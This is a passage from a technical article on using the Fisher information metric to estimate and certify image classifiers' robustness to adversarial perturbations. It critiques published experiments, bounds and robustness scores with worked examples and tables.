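A short step of length ε along the top eigenvector moves the output by ε√λ₁(x). If the output kept up that speed and headed straight for the nearest tie, it would arrive when

ε = δ/√λ₁(x)

This local estimate takes little compute, since it needs only two probabilities and one eigenvalue, but it can be too high or too low. The output may change faster or more slowly as the input moves away from x, and the top eigenvector may not point towards the nearest tie.

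A guarantee needs a speed limit. Suppose √λ₁ is at most L at every input within a distance r of x, and a perturbation η shorter than r produces a tie. As the input moves in a straight line from x to x + η, the output traces a path no longer than L‖η‖. The path ends at a tie, so its length is at least δ, the length of the shortest path to any tie. Therefore

‖η‖ ≥ δ/L

and no perturbation shorter than both r and δ/L can change the answer.

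Shi-Garrier starts from an equivalent definition, in which a classifier is robust at x if every input within Euclidean distance ε of x is also within carried-back distance δ of x. This condition is intractable for a real network, so Shi-Garrier replaces it with a condition on G at x alone, which amounts to ε ≤ δ/√λ₁(x). Shi-Garrier acknowledges that the replacement does not guarantee robustness for an arbitrary δ.

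L is hard to find. Sampling inputs around x can miss the most sensitive one, which makes L too small and the supposed guarantee too strong. A proof needs an upper bound, such as λ₁ ≤ ½‖J‖² combined with a limit on ‖J‖.

### A case with a known answer

Logistic regression, the two-class classifier without hidden layers, allows an exact check. The gap between its logits is s = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, so the inputs at which the two classes tie form a flat plane at distance s/‖w‖ from x. If the leading class has probability p, then s = log(p/(1 − p)) and λ₁ = p(1 − p)‖w‖². √λ₁ is largest at a tie, where it equals ½‖w‖.

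At p = 0.99, s is 4.60, δ is 1.37 and √λ₁ is 0.0995‖w‖. The table gives the distances in units of 1/‖w‖, with L set to ½‖w‖:

| Probability p | Guaranteed bound | True distance | Local estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.403 | 0.405 | 0.411 |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 2.20 | 3.09 |
| 0.99 | 2.74 | 4.60 | 13.8 |
| 0.9999 | 3.10 | 9.21 | 155 |
| 0.999999 | 3.14 | 13.8 | 1,569 |

All three nearly agree when the prediction is uncertain, but at p = 0.999999 the local estimate is 114 times too large. This error is dangerous because it makes the classifier look much harder to fool than it is.

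The cause is saturation. At p = 0.999999, the first half of the path to the tie covers only 4% of the output distance. The local estimate extrapolates from the start of that path, where the output changes most slowly.

The guaranteed bound, by contrast, is too small, because it assumes that √λ₁ takes its maximum value everywhere. Since δ never exceeds π/2, the bound never exceeds π/‖w‖, however far away the tie is. Using an upper limit on √λ₁ that holds only near x gives a larger bound. At p = 0.99, √λ₁ stays below 0.413‖w‖ within a distance of 3.3/‖w‖ of x, which raises the bound from 2.74/‖w‖ to 3.3/‖w‖. At p = 0.999999, the same refinement raises it from 3.14/‖w‖ to 10.1/‖w‖. The refinement is easy here because λ₁ has a known formula at every point, but a deep network has no such formula.

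### Rescaling the logits

Practitioners often divide a network's logits by a constant, called the temperature, to make its stated probabilities more realistic. Rescaling moves no decision boundary, but it does change the Fisher quantities, as the case with p = 0.99 shows (λ₁ is in units of ‖w‖², and w is the original weight vector):

| Logits multiplied by | p | λ₁ | Guaranteed bound | True distance | Local estimate |
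|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.0024 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.68 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 2.74 | 4.60 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 1 − 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.31 | 4.60 | 1.5 billion |

The eigenvalue falls whether the logits grow or shrink, so it cannot rank classifiers by robustness unless their logits are on a comparable scale. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless propose two robustness scores, the average of λ₁ over a dataset and the average of 1/λ₁. They take a confident output with a small λ₁ to indicate a stable and robust region, and a nearly uniform output to indicate that small perturbations can easily flip the prediction. The table contradicts both readings, since exactly the same perturbation flips the prediction of the least and the most confident versions. The average of 1/λ₁ is especially unreliable because a single saturated input can outweigh the rest of the dataset.

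Shrinking the logits also brings both the estimate and the bound closer to the truth. With K classes, as the multiplier approaches zero, the local estimate approaches

(z₁ − z₂)/(√2 ‖J_c‖)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two largest logits and J_c is J with its average row subtracted from every row. The guaranteed bound approaches the same expression with the largest ‖J_c‖ within reach. This limit no longer involves probabilities. It expresses a simpler fact, that the gap between two logits cannot close faster than √2‖J_c‖ per unit of input change.

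The simpler logit bound is often better than the Fisher bound. Picot and colleagues' formula for two classes implies that δ is at most half the gap z₁ − z₂, and extra classes can only reduce δ for a given gap. If L comes from the inequality λ₁ ≤ ½‖J‖², the Fisher bound is therefore never tighter than the logit bound computed from the same limit on ‖J‖. The Fisher bound can be tighter only with a sharper limit on λ₁, for example in a network whose logits change steeply only where the output is saturated.

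### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the answer at a given input. Many certificates rest on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the logits can move per unit of input change. Shi-Garrier describes one design that adds a class meaning "not certified". The logit of this class is the second-highest ordinary logit plus the most that a perturbation of length ε could narrow the gap between it and the highest. If an ordinary class still has the highest logit after this addition, no such perturbation can change the answer.

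Other networks use orthogonal weights to keep C at 1. Dividing any network's logits by its C also brings the constant to 1, without changing the network's answers or robustness. But computing C exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

A small algebraic slip can make such a certificate wrong. Shi-Garrier's thesis certifies perturbations of length up to ε when the gap between the top two logits exceeds Cε/2, but the correct threshold is √2Cε. For a classifier with one input x and logits x/√2 and −x/√2, C is 1 and the gap at x = 1 is about 1.41. The published condition would certify every perturbation shorter than 2.8 at that point, although a change of length 1 can produce a tie.

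Randomised smoothing, which Li and colleagues studied, classifies an image by a vote over many noisy copies of it. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Applying the Fisher bound here requires no Lipschitz constant, because the noise alone limits how fast the vote probabilities can change. Moving the image by η moves the distribution of its noisy copies by a Fisher length of ‖η‖/σ. Reducing each copy to a class label discards information, which never increases a Fisher length. So √λ₁ is at most 1/σ everywhere for the vote probabilities, and no perturbation shorter than σδ can change the winning class.

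If the winner has 99% of the votes and its only rival has 1%, this guarantees 1.37σ. Li and colleagues' guarantee from Rényi divergence, at order 1/2, also depends only on the Fisher–Rao margin and gives slightly more, 1.43σ. The best possible guarantee from these two probabilities is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. It gives 2.33σ here and grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity, while σδ stops at 1.57σ. In practice the vote probabilities come from random samples, so the certificate carries a small chance of error. More noise increases σ but also makes the images harder to classify.

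In a 2024 thesis, Shi-Garrier wrote that information-geometric tools had produced no provable guarantees of robustness, but also mentioned a smoothing method based on information geometry, with noise that varies by direction. The order-1/2 bound is in effect a provable information-geometric guarantee, whatever it was originally called.

### Chosen directions and random noise

Random noise makes a poor attack, as the eigenvalues of G showed earlier. A perturbation in the worst direction produces at least d/(K−1) times the average KL divergence of random perturbations of the same length, so noise must be at least √(d/(K−1)) times longer to have the same average effect.

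The factor is at least about 18 for CIFAR-10 and 12 for ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels. For Sengupta and Anastasio's chest X-rays, which have only two classes, it is at least 1,024. The factor equals these minimums only when all K−1 eigenvalues are equal. If one eigenvalue dominates, it approaches √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared how long random noise and the best perturbation must be to change the answer. If the boundary is flat, only the component of the noise perpendicular to it counts. That component is typically 1/√d of the noise's length, so the noise must be about √d times as long as the best perturbation. The number of classes affects their result only logarithmically. The number of classes matters more for KL divergence, because noise in any direction the output responds to raises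 the divergence, whether or not it leads towards a tie between classes.

They also considered an attacker who is restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace but can choose the best direction within it. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted minimum, so a subspace with 1% of the dimensions requires one only ten times as long. In each of four networks, the measured factor at 1%, averaged over 1,000 images, was between 10.4 and 11.0. The agreement was closer for larger subspaces.

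The proof allows for a curved boundary only if its radius of curvature is at least 5d/m times the input's distance from it. For a single random direction on ImageNet, that factor is more than 750,000. Fawzi and colleagues examined two-dimensional slices of real boundaries and judged them flat enough for subspaces with a thousandth of the input's dimensions. This supports the rule for mostly random noise, but doesn't provide the same support for a single random direction.

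### Limits set by the data

Everything so far depends on a particular network. Other results limit how robust any classifier could be, given how the data are distributed in the input space. Where such a limit applies, it also bounds the robustness that any certificate can guarantee.

Most of these results use concentration of measure. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, nearly all points lie close to any given equator, because each coordinate of a random point is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045, of the radius. A hemisphere is therefore a short distance from almost every point outside it. An isoperimetric inequality, which identifies the shape with the smallest neighbourhood for a given volume, extends this result to any region that covers half the sphere. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same type of inequality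 to networks with random weights.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out that some of the theorems derive fooling inputs from a classifier's ordinary errors, while others apply even to a classifier that makes none.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, took the first approach. Their two classes were concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet a search along the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on that sphere. The closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart, and a move of 0.3 straight outwards reaches the other class.

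"Adversarial Spheres" proves that if a classifier has accuracy a on the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error there is at most about Φ⁻¹(a)/√d. This distance is largest when all the errors lie in a single cap, but even a small cap extends close to the equator, where most of the sphere's area lies. At 99% accuracy and d = 500, the limit is 0.104. To double it, errors must be about 6,000 times rarer. The networks trained in the paper came close to this limit.

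Fooling inputs are still avoidable, even for the two spheres. A simpler network that separates the classes with an ellipsoid learned to do so perfectly when given unlimited new training points. When trained on only a million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect solution requires. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to build a robust classifier for the spheres. The nearest-neighbour rule fails because a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to points on the inner sphere than to other points on its own.

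Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made no assumption about errors, but supposed that a smooth function generates every image from a list of independent Gaussian random numbers. If changing the list never moves the image farther than the length of the change, and no class covers more than half the images, then at least 83% of images have a perturbation of length at most 2 that changes the classifier's answer. An image typically has a length of about the square root of the number of random numbers, so a perturbation of length 2 is about a fifth of the image's length with 100 random numbers and a fiftieth with 10,000.

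The limit is exact when the two classes are equally common, the boundary between them is flat in the space of random numbers, and the generator preserves distances. A related theorem shows that two classifiers that rarely disagree on ordinary images share many fooling perturbations. This is one possible explanation for Szegedy and colleagues' finding that perturbations transfer between networks. Fawzi and colleagues also note that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, then no smooth generator with many independent inputs can describe natural images.

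Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced the generator with a limit on density. Suppose that each pixel value lies between 0 and 1, that the probability density of a class never exceeds U, and that the classifier assigns at most half of all possible inputs to that class. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or has a fooling input within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

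1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The paper's final formula has 2πε² in the exponent, but its lemma gives πε². For a class spread evenly over all possible inputs, U is 1, and a perturbation of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of its members in any number of dimensions.

Real classes are far from evenly spread, so U can be enormous. If a class of CIFAR-10 images occupied only half the range of each coordinate, U would be 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula would be uninformative for ε below about 26. That is more than the typical distance between two random points in the whole space, which is 22.6.

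Shafahi and colleagues recognised that U matters more than dimension. If each pixel of a handwritten digit is replaced with a b × b block of identical pixels, the Euclidean length of the image is multiplied by b. They proved that the fundamental limit on robustness is also multiplied by b, so the extra pixels make the task no harder relative to the length of the image. Ordinary training produced more vulnerable networks for larger digits, but adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling. CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable than classifiers of enlarged digits with almost the same number of coordinates. Shafahi and colleagues attributed much of this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which should lower U. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of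 size.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) makes the boldest claim. Its theorem covers every classifier, including a person who labels images on a screen, and assumes nothing about the distribution of real photographs. It applies to any class that contains at most half of all possible images. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels per colour, the formulas imply that more than 99% of the images in such a class can be moved to another class by changing at most 633 of the 150,528 values, or by a perturbation of Euclidean length 6.3. The customary ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value allows a Euclidean length of up to 6.1.

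The theorem's weakness is that its "99% of the images" refers to all possible images, counted equally, and nearly all of them look like static. To show that their bound is nearly the best possible, Dai and Gifford use a classifier that checks whether an image's total brightness is above or below half the maximum. A random image has an average brightness so close to one half that a perturbation of length less than 1 usually changes the answer. For a photograph whose average brightness is 0.4, the perturbation needs a length of about 39. Both cases are consistent with the theorem, but it sets no limit on how robust a classifier can be on photographs, because they make up a tiny share of the images it counts.

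### Whether real images meet the assumptions

Shi-Garrier raises three objections to explanations based on high dimension. Classifiers with two inputs can also be brittle, some models with many inputs resist a wide range of attacks, and human vision copes with high-dimensional images. The first objection is weak because the theorems show that high dimension is enough under certain conditions, not that it is the only cause. The other two suggest that real images do not satisfy those conditions.

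Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a classifier withstands perturbations of length ε on all but a small fraction of inputs, nearly all of at least one class must lie in a tiny part of the region the classifier assigns to it. For inputs with d coordinates, scaled to lie within a ball of radius 1, that part has at most exp(−dε) of the region's volume, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ when d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01. The part is this small because safe inputs must be at least ε from the region's edge, and in high dimensions almost all the volume is close to the edge.

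Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the small sets that the classes occupy are also far enough apart. Small volume alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small set. In one of their examples, the first class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point on a high-dimensional sphere, with distances from that point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. With a flat boundary between them, only a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second lie within 0.01 of the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem still holds but does not rule out a robust classifier here, because the density of the first class has no upper limit. The existence proof gives no general method for finding a robust classifier from training data.

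To test the effect of resolution on real images, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, which kept the content the same while varying the number of coordinates. As resolution increased, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the input space, contrary to the assumptions behind most of the concentration theorems. Fooling the classifiers nevertheless became easier, for both standard networks and those built to be more robust. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only a slightly larger change than causing any error, and the difference shrank as resolution rose.

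The concentration theorems therefore cannot fully explain why image classifiers are vulnerable. Another possibility, for which Shi-Garrier cites work by Bubeck and colleagues, is that limited data can contain enough information to identify a robust classifier, but finding it takes more computation than is feasible. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of resolution comes mainly from how image data interact with high-dimensional geometry or from the architecture of the networks.

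## Measured tests of the prediction

If the Fisher metric is a good guide to fooling inputs, a shorter step should be enough to change a classifier's answer along the top eigenvector of G(x) than along the gradient, and inputs with a larger λ1 should be easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues tested both predictions on networks that are now old: LeNet-5 for handwritten digits, a reduced VGG network for CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet-152 for ImageNet.

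### The spectral step against the gradient step

For each test image, the experiment searched for the shortest step that changed the predicted class, once along the loss gradient and once along the top eigenvector. The table gives the mean Euclidean length of that step and the share of images that each method fooled.

| Data | Gradient step | Spectral step | Saving | Fooled by gradient | Fooled by eigenvector |
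|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.11 | 1.80 | 15% | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 5% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 2% | 100% | 100% |

The spectral step is shorter on all three datasets, but only slightly on photographs. The small difference there is consistent with the algebra, since the two directions nearly coincide when a single rival class has most of the remaining probability.

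To save computation on ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues estimated G from about 200 sampled labels, which may also have narrowed the gap. If every sampled label is the correct class, the estimated top eigenvector lies along the loss gradient, so the two attacks are often the same on images the network classifies with very high confidence. The published averages also have no measure of spread, so a difference of 0.01 may be due to chance.

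The paper tests the second prediction by plotting the shortest fooling step against λ1 for 800 images from the digits and CIFAR-10. The step length fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of λ1, which the paper presents as evidence that λ1 measures vulnerability.

The shape of the line points to a less interesting explanation. Under the local estimate δ/√λ1, making λ1 a hundred times larger should divide the length by ten, which gives a curve. Saturation, on the other hand, produces a straight line. In logistic regression with a confident prediction, λ1 is about ‖w‖² exp(−s), where s is the gap between the logits. The true distance to a tie, s/‖w‖, is then approximately

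(2 log ‖w‖ − log λ1)/‖w‖

Each tenfold fall in λ1 adds 2.3/‖w‖ to the distance, and all of the variation comes from the logit gap. The plot may therefore mostly show that confident answers are harder to change. The logit gap would measure this without any eigenvectors, but Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with λ1.

### Perturbations that transfer

The same paper reports how well spectral perturbations of length 2.0 transfer between four networks that classify digits. Two of them, marked "adv" below, had undergone adversarial training with gradient steps and used a smoother activation function than the other two. All four classified more than 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

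| Made for | Fools LeNet | Fools VGG | Fools LeNet-adv | Fools VGG-adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 100% | 53.6% | 27.9% | 15.1% |
| VGG | 62.0% | 100% | 17.8% | 29.2% |
| LeNet-adv | 88.5% | 76.9% | 100% | 94.2% |
| VGG-adv | 82.2% | 74.5% | 90.0% | 100% |

Perturbations made for the ordinary networks fooled the adversarially trained ones 23% of the time on average, compared with 81% in the opposite direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on gradient steps gives less specific protection against the spectral step, but they leave the question open. The table contains no gradient perturbations for comparison, so the asymmetry may be unrelated to the Fisher metric. The change of activation function could also have contributed.

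The 100% entries are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which the spectral step needed a length of 2.1 to fool the network on 90% of digits. They would make sense if the table includes only the perturbed digits that had already fooled the network they were made for. In that case, the other entries overstate how often an attacker would succeed, and the table doesn't show how well adversarial training resists a direct attack.

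### Flat regions and failed attacks

A network can look almost completely insensitive under the Fisher metric and still be easy to fool. The clearest case began with Nayebi and Ganguli, who trained digit classifiers with a penalty that pushes each unit into a flat part of its activation function. They took the idea from the branches of biological neurons, which often act like switches and do not respond to small changes in their input. For a sigmoid unit, whose output σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the penalty is the slope σ(1 − σ).

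They then attacked the networks with gradient-sign steps of 0.25 per pixel, the size Goodfellow and colleagues had used. The table lists accuracy on the altered digits.

| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Adversarial | 81.7% | 91.0% | 83.8% |
| Saturating penalty | 94.4% | 94.6% | 98.5% |

The saturated networks did best even though they were trained without fooling inputs, and they still classified 95% to 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

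The Fisher metric seemed to explain why the saturated network resisted attack. When Nayebi and Ganguli gradually blended one digit into another, the saturated network's output barely changed for most of the way and then jumped, while an ordinary network's output changed more smoothly. At the jump, only one singular value of the saturated network's Jacobian grew large, compared with several for the ordinary network. They argued that an attacker would struggle to get through regions where the output barely changes and would have few directions to exploit. Stronger attacks appeared to confirm this. In some cases, such as trying to make the network classify a 3 as a 7, even 30 million steps of a standard optimiser failed.

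In a reply, *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own saturated networks and got similarly high accuracy under the gradient-sign attack. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images the whole gradient was zero, so the attack left those images unchanged.

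These zeros come from rounding. In single-precision arithmetic, a sigmoid unit's output rounds to 1 once its input exceeds about 17, so the computed slope σ(1 − σ) is 0. Brendel and Bethge made the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient, which barely changes the units' outputs but makes the slopes large enough to represent. They then applied the resulting perturbation to the original saturated network. For the ReLU network, they scaled down the final layer instead.

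| Network | Unaltered digits | Usual attack | Attack with stable gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| Saturated ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would defeat the original networks. But the long optimisation runs are weak evidence that those networks are robust, because the runs relied on gradients of the same kind.

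The Fisher metric explains why flatness around an input offers so little protection against fooling. In every network, the Fisher distance between an output that gives "3" probability 1 and an output that gives "7" probability 1 is π. If the straight path between two images with these outputs has Euclidean length D, the output must move at an average rate of at least π/D along it. Flattening one stretch of the path therefore makes another stretch steeper. The smallest change that fools the network at an image x depends on how far x is from the steep stretch, and that distance can't be determined from the flatness around x.

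Nayebi and Ganguli also proposed a mechanism that does not rely on flatness. In their saturated networks, most weights were close to zero and a few were very large. For a linear classifier, the smallest L∞ change that produces a tie is the score gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and concentrating the weights on a few inputs reduces that sum. In simulations with 20,000 coordinates, heavier-tailed weights raised the required change by almost 40%, relative to the typical size of an input coordinate. Weights sampled from a layer of a saturated network raised it by up to 300% compared with weights from an ordinary network. The advantage disappears when the change is measured by its Euclidean length, because then only the Euclidean length of the weight vector matters.

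### The largest eigenvalue as a robustness score

Rounding can also inflate a robustness score that doesn't rely on an attack. CLEVER, a score from 2018, samples gradients around an input to estimate how fast the output can change nearby, and from that how large a perturbation must be to fool the network. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, put a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network to round each pixel value to a fixed level. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so the network appears extremely robust. CLEVER applies only to functions without jumps, but replacing each jump with a steep enough ramp meets that condition, and random samples will still almost always miss the ramps.

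The same trick makes λ1 uninformative. Rounding every pixel to the nearest of 256 levels doesn't change ordinary 8-bit images or fooling images stored in that format, but it makes G(x) the zero matrix, so λ1 is zero.

Zhang and colleagues present their two scores, the averages of the eigenvalue λ1 and of 1/λ1, as independent of any attack. They computed both on 500 CIFAR-10 images and compared the results with two 20-step attacks. PGD had a limit of 8/255, and the Carlini–Wagner attack used an optimiser to look for a short perturbation. The paper reports the same eigenvalues elsewhere for adversarially trained networks, so the comparison seems to use networks of that kind.

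| Network | Mean λ1 | Mean 1/λ1 | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 125 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5 | 54.6% | 94.8% |

Both scores rank VGG16 first and DenseNet121 last, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does. They order the two networks in between differently, although they summarise the same eigenvalues. The mean of λ1 gives the same order as both CLEVER and an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, but this is weak support because all three are computed from the network's gradients.

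VGG16's first place contradicts the paper's theoretical ranking, which is, from least to most robust, DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. That ranking comes from multiplying limits on how much each layer can magnify a change. The product is only an upper bound, so a network with a higher bound can still be less sensitive than one with a lower bound. Elsewhere in the paper, VGG16 comes last on CIFAR-10, with a mean 1/λ1 of 1.04.

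One saturated image with λ1 of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would be enough to produce VGG16's very large second score, even if the other 499 images contributed nothing. The score is unstable for other networks too. For a ResNet18 trained against Carlini–Wagner perturbations, it is 186 in one table and 125 in another, although the mean λ1 differs by only 6%.

Saturation can both lower λ1 and make gradient attacks fail, so it might also explain why PGD did relatively badly against VGG16. Zhang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which is less prone to fail for this reason.

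Adversarial training provides a more direct test. When Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 against Carlini–Wagner perturbations, its mean λ1 fell from 2.38 to 0.82, and the success rate of that attack fell by a similar proportion, from 93.6% to 29.6%. PGD still succeeded 86.7% of the time. The researchers set the PGD result aside because the training had used a different attack, but a score presented as independent of the attack should not track the weaker of two. Anyone who judged the network's robustness by the fall in λ1 would have greatly overestimated it.

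Comparisons between datasets go wrong as well. These results are for ResNet18:

| Data | Mean λ1 | Mean 1/λ1 | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 5.7 | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.11 | 1.4 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Chest X-rays | 5.95 | 36.3 | 37.1% | 98.9% |

The ImageNet classifier's mean λ1, a measure of sensitivity, is less than a fifth of the X-ray classifier's, yet nearly every attack on the ImageNet classifier succeeds. This is probably because λ1 doesn't account for the margin δ. When the classifier spreads its probability thinly over many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, both λ1 and the margin can be small.

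The mean of 1/λ1 does better here, again giving the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack. However, on CIFAR-100 this mean is four times as high for ViT-B-16 as for ResNet18, even though the attack succeeds slightly more often against ViT-B-16 (65.2% compared with 62.1%).

Computing the score λ1 from gradients took about three times as long as running PGD on CIFAR-100 with ResNet18. The score may be most useful as a diagnostic alongside attacks, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

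### Sensitive pixels in medical images

Sengupta and Anastasio used the metric to find which parts of a medical image a classifier's answer depends on. They projected each image onto the leading eigenvectors of G(x), which splits it into a sensitive part and a remainder. Their three tasks were sorting retinal scans into three classes, detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, and detecting a faint artificial spot in simulated brain scans. In the brain-scan task, with a small network and a spot in a known place, the sensitive part clustered around the spot.

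They then replaced 1%, 2% or 3% of the pixels with noise. Performance fell more when they chose the pixels with the largest values in the sensitive part than when they chose those with the smallest values in the remainder. In every task, for both VGG16 and ResNet18, this difference was larger than for any of six established methods of ranking pixels by importance.

This supports the link between local sensitivity and performance, but is weaker evidence for the Fisher metric in particular. The X-ray and brain-scan tasks have only two classes, so the sensitive part is a multiple of the gradient of the logit difference and ranks the pixels in the same order. The six comparison methods did not include this gradient.

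The comparison also chose the least important pixels differently for the Fisher method. For every other method, it took them from the same map as the most important pixels, but for the Fisher method it took them from the remainder, which is usually almost identical to the original image. The remainder's smallest values are therefore mostly at pixels whose input values are close to zero, whatever their effect on the output.

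A further test showed that the sensitive directions are local. After a gradient-sign attack on the retinal scans and X-rays, the map of the sensitive part had almost no correlation with the map before the attack. Sengupta and Anastasio stress that their measure ranks directions only for very small changes. The effect of a larger change also depends on its sign, the margin between classes and the network's nonlinearity.

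### A score that does not depend on units

Rescaling the pixels changes λ1, even when the network's answers stay the same. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, designed an influence measure that avoids this. It applies to changes in the input, the weights or both, and gives the largest squared change in some quantity f per squared unit of Fisher length:

FI = ∇f G⁺ ∇fᵀ

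Here ∇f is the gradient of f, written as a row, and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which inverts G along the responsive directions and sends the ignored ones to zero. Shu and Zhu prove that FI stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so it can be used to compare, say, the weights of a convolutional layer with the scale factors of a normalisation layer, which have no natural common unit. They applied FI to ResNet50 and DenseNet121 to look for outliers in the data, compare architectures and locate vulnerable areas of an image.

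The invariance has a price. Suppose f is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y. As before, let Q be the matrix with columns √pₖ gₖ, so that G = QQᵀ. The gradient of the loss is −g_y, which is column y of Q divided by −√p_y. Substituting this into the formula gives

FI = (1/p_y) × [entry (y, y) of Qᵀ(QQᵀ)⁺Q]

The matrix in brackets is a projection. Because Σ pₖgₖ = 0, it sends the unit vector (√p₁, …, √p_K) to zero. If G has its full rank of K−1, it leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged, so its entry (y, y) is 1 − p_y. The result is

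FI = (1 − p_y)/p_y

For a correct class with probability 0.99, this measure is 0.0101 in every network that meets the rank condition, whether the smallest fooling perturbation is long or short. The value is the same for changes to the input and to any layer's weights. Because the measure does not depend on Euclidean length, it cannot distinguish a fragile network from a robust one. It can be more informative when G has a lower rank, for example when only a few pixels may change, and the formula then gives an upper limit.

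### Uses in language models

*Breach in the Shield* (2025) extends the influence measure to language models. A model generates text by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, so the paper computes the measure for each token, averages over the random choices of earlier tokens, and combines the results for the whole sequence. An embedding, the list of numbers that represents one token, usually has far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens, so G cannot reach full rank for changes to a single embedding, and the measure need not reduce to the model's confidence.

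*Jacobian Scopes* uses the input Fisher matrix of an embedding to work out which earlier tokens influenced a prediction. For each token, it measures how strongly the next-token distribution can shift when the embedding changes in the direction that affects the distribution most. This is most useful when many continuations are plausible, because a method based on one token's score would require an arbitrary choice among them.

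Neither use tests the prediction about the smallest fooling change. Picozzi's close match between predicted and measured divergences doesn't test it either, since it concerns small changes to internal activations, in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Typed text also poses a practical obstacle, because it consists of whole tokens, and a short step from one token's embedding rarely lands on another's.

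### Why training produces sensitive directions

The Fisher metric can identify the directions in which a trained network is sensitive, but it does not explain why training produces them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature of the data useful if it helps predict the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst small perturbation. They claim that images contain many useful features that are not robust, and that a network trained only for accuracy will rely on these too, even though people do not notice them.

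"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested this prediction by perturbing each CIFAR-10 training image so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeling the image as that class. To a person, most of the new labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly. In a stricter version, the original class determined the new label, so a network that learned from the visible content would give wrong answers on the test images. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

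A small example connects this to G. Suppose there are two equally common classes and two independent, normally distributed measurements. The first has a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second has means of 0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by twice its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 2 and 400. At the centre of a class:

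| Measurements used | Accuracy | Distance to a tie | λ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 84.1% | 1 | 0.42 |
| Both | 98.7% | 0.025 | 7.3 |

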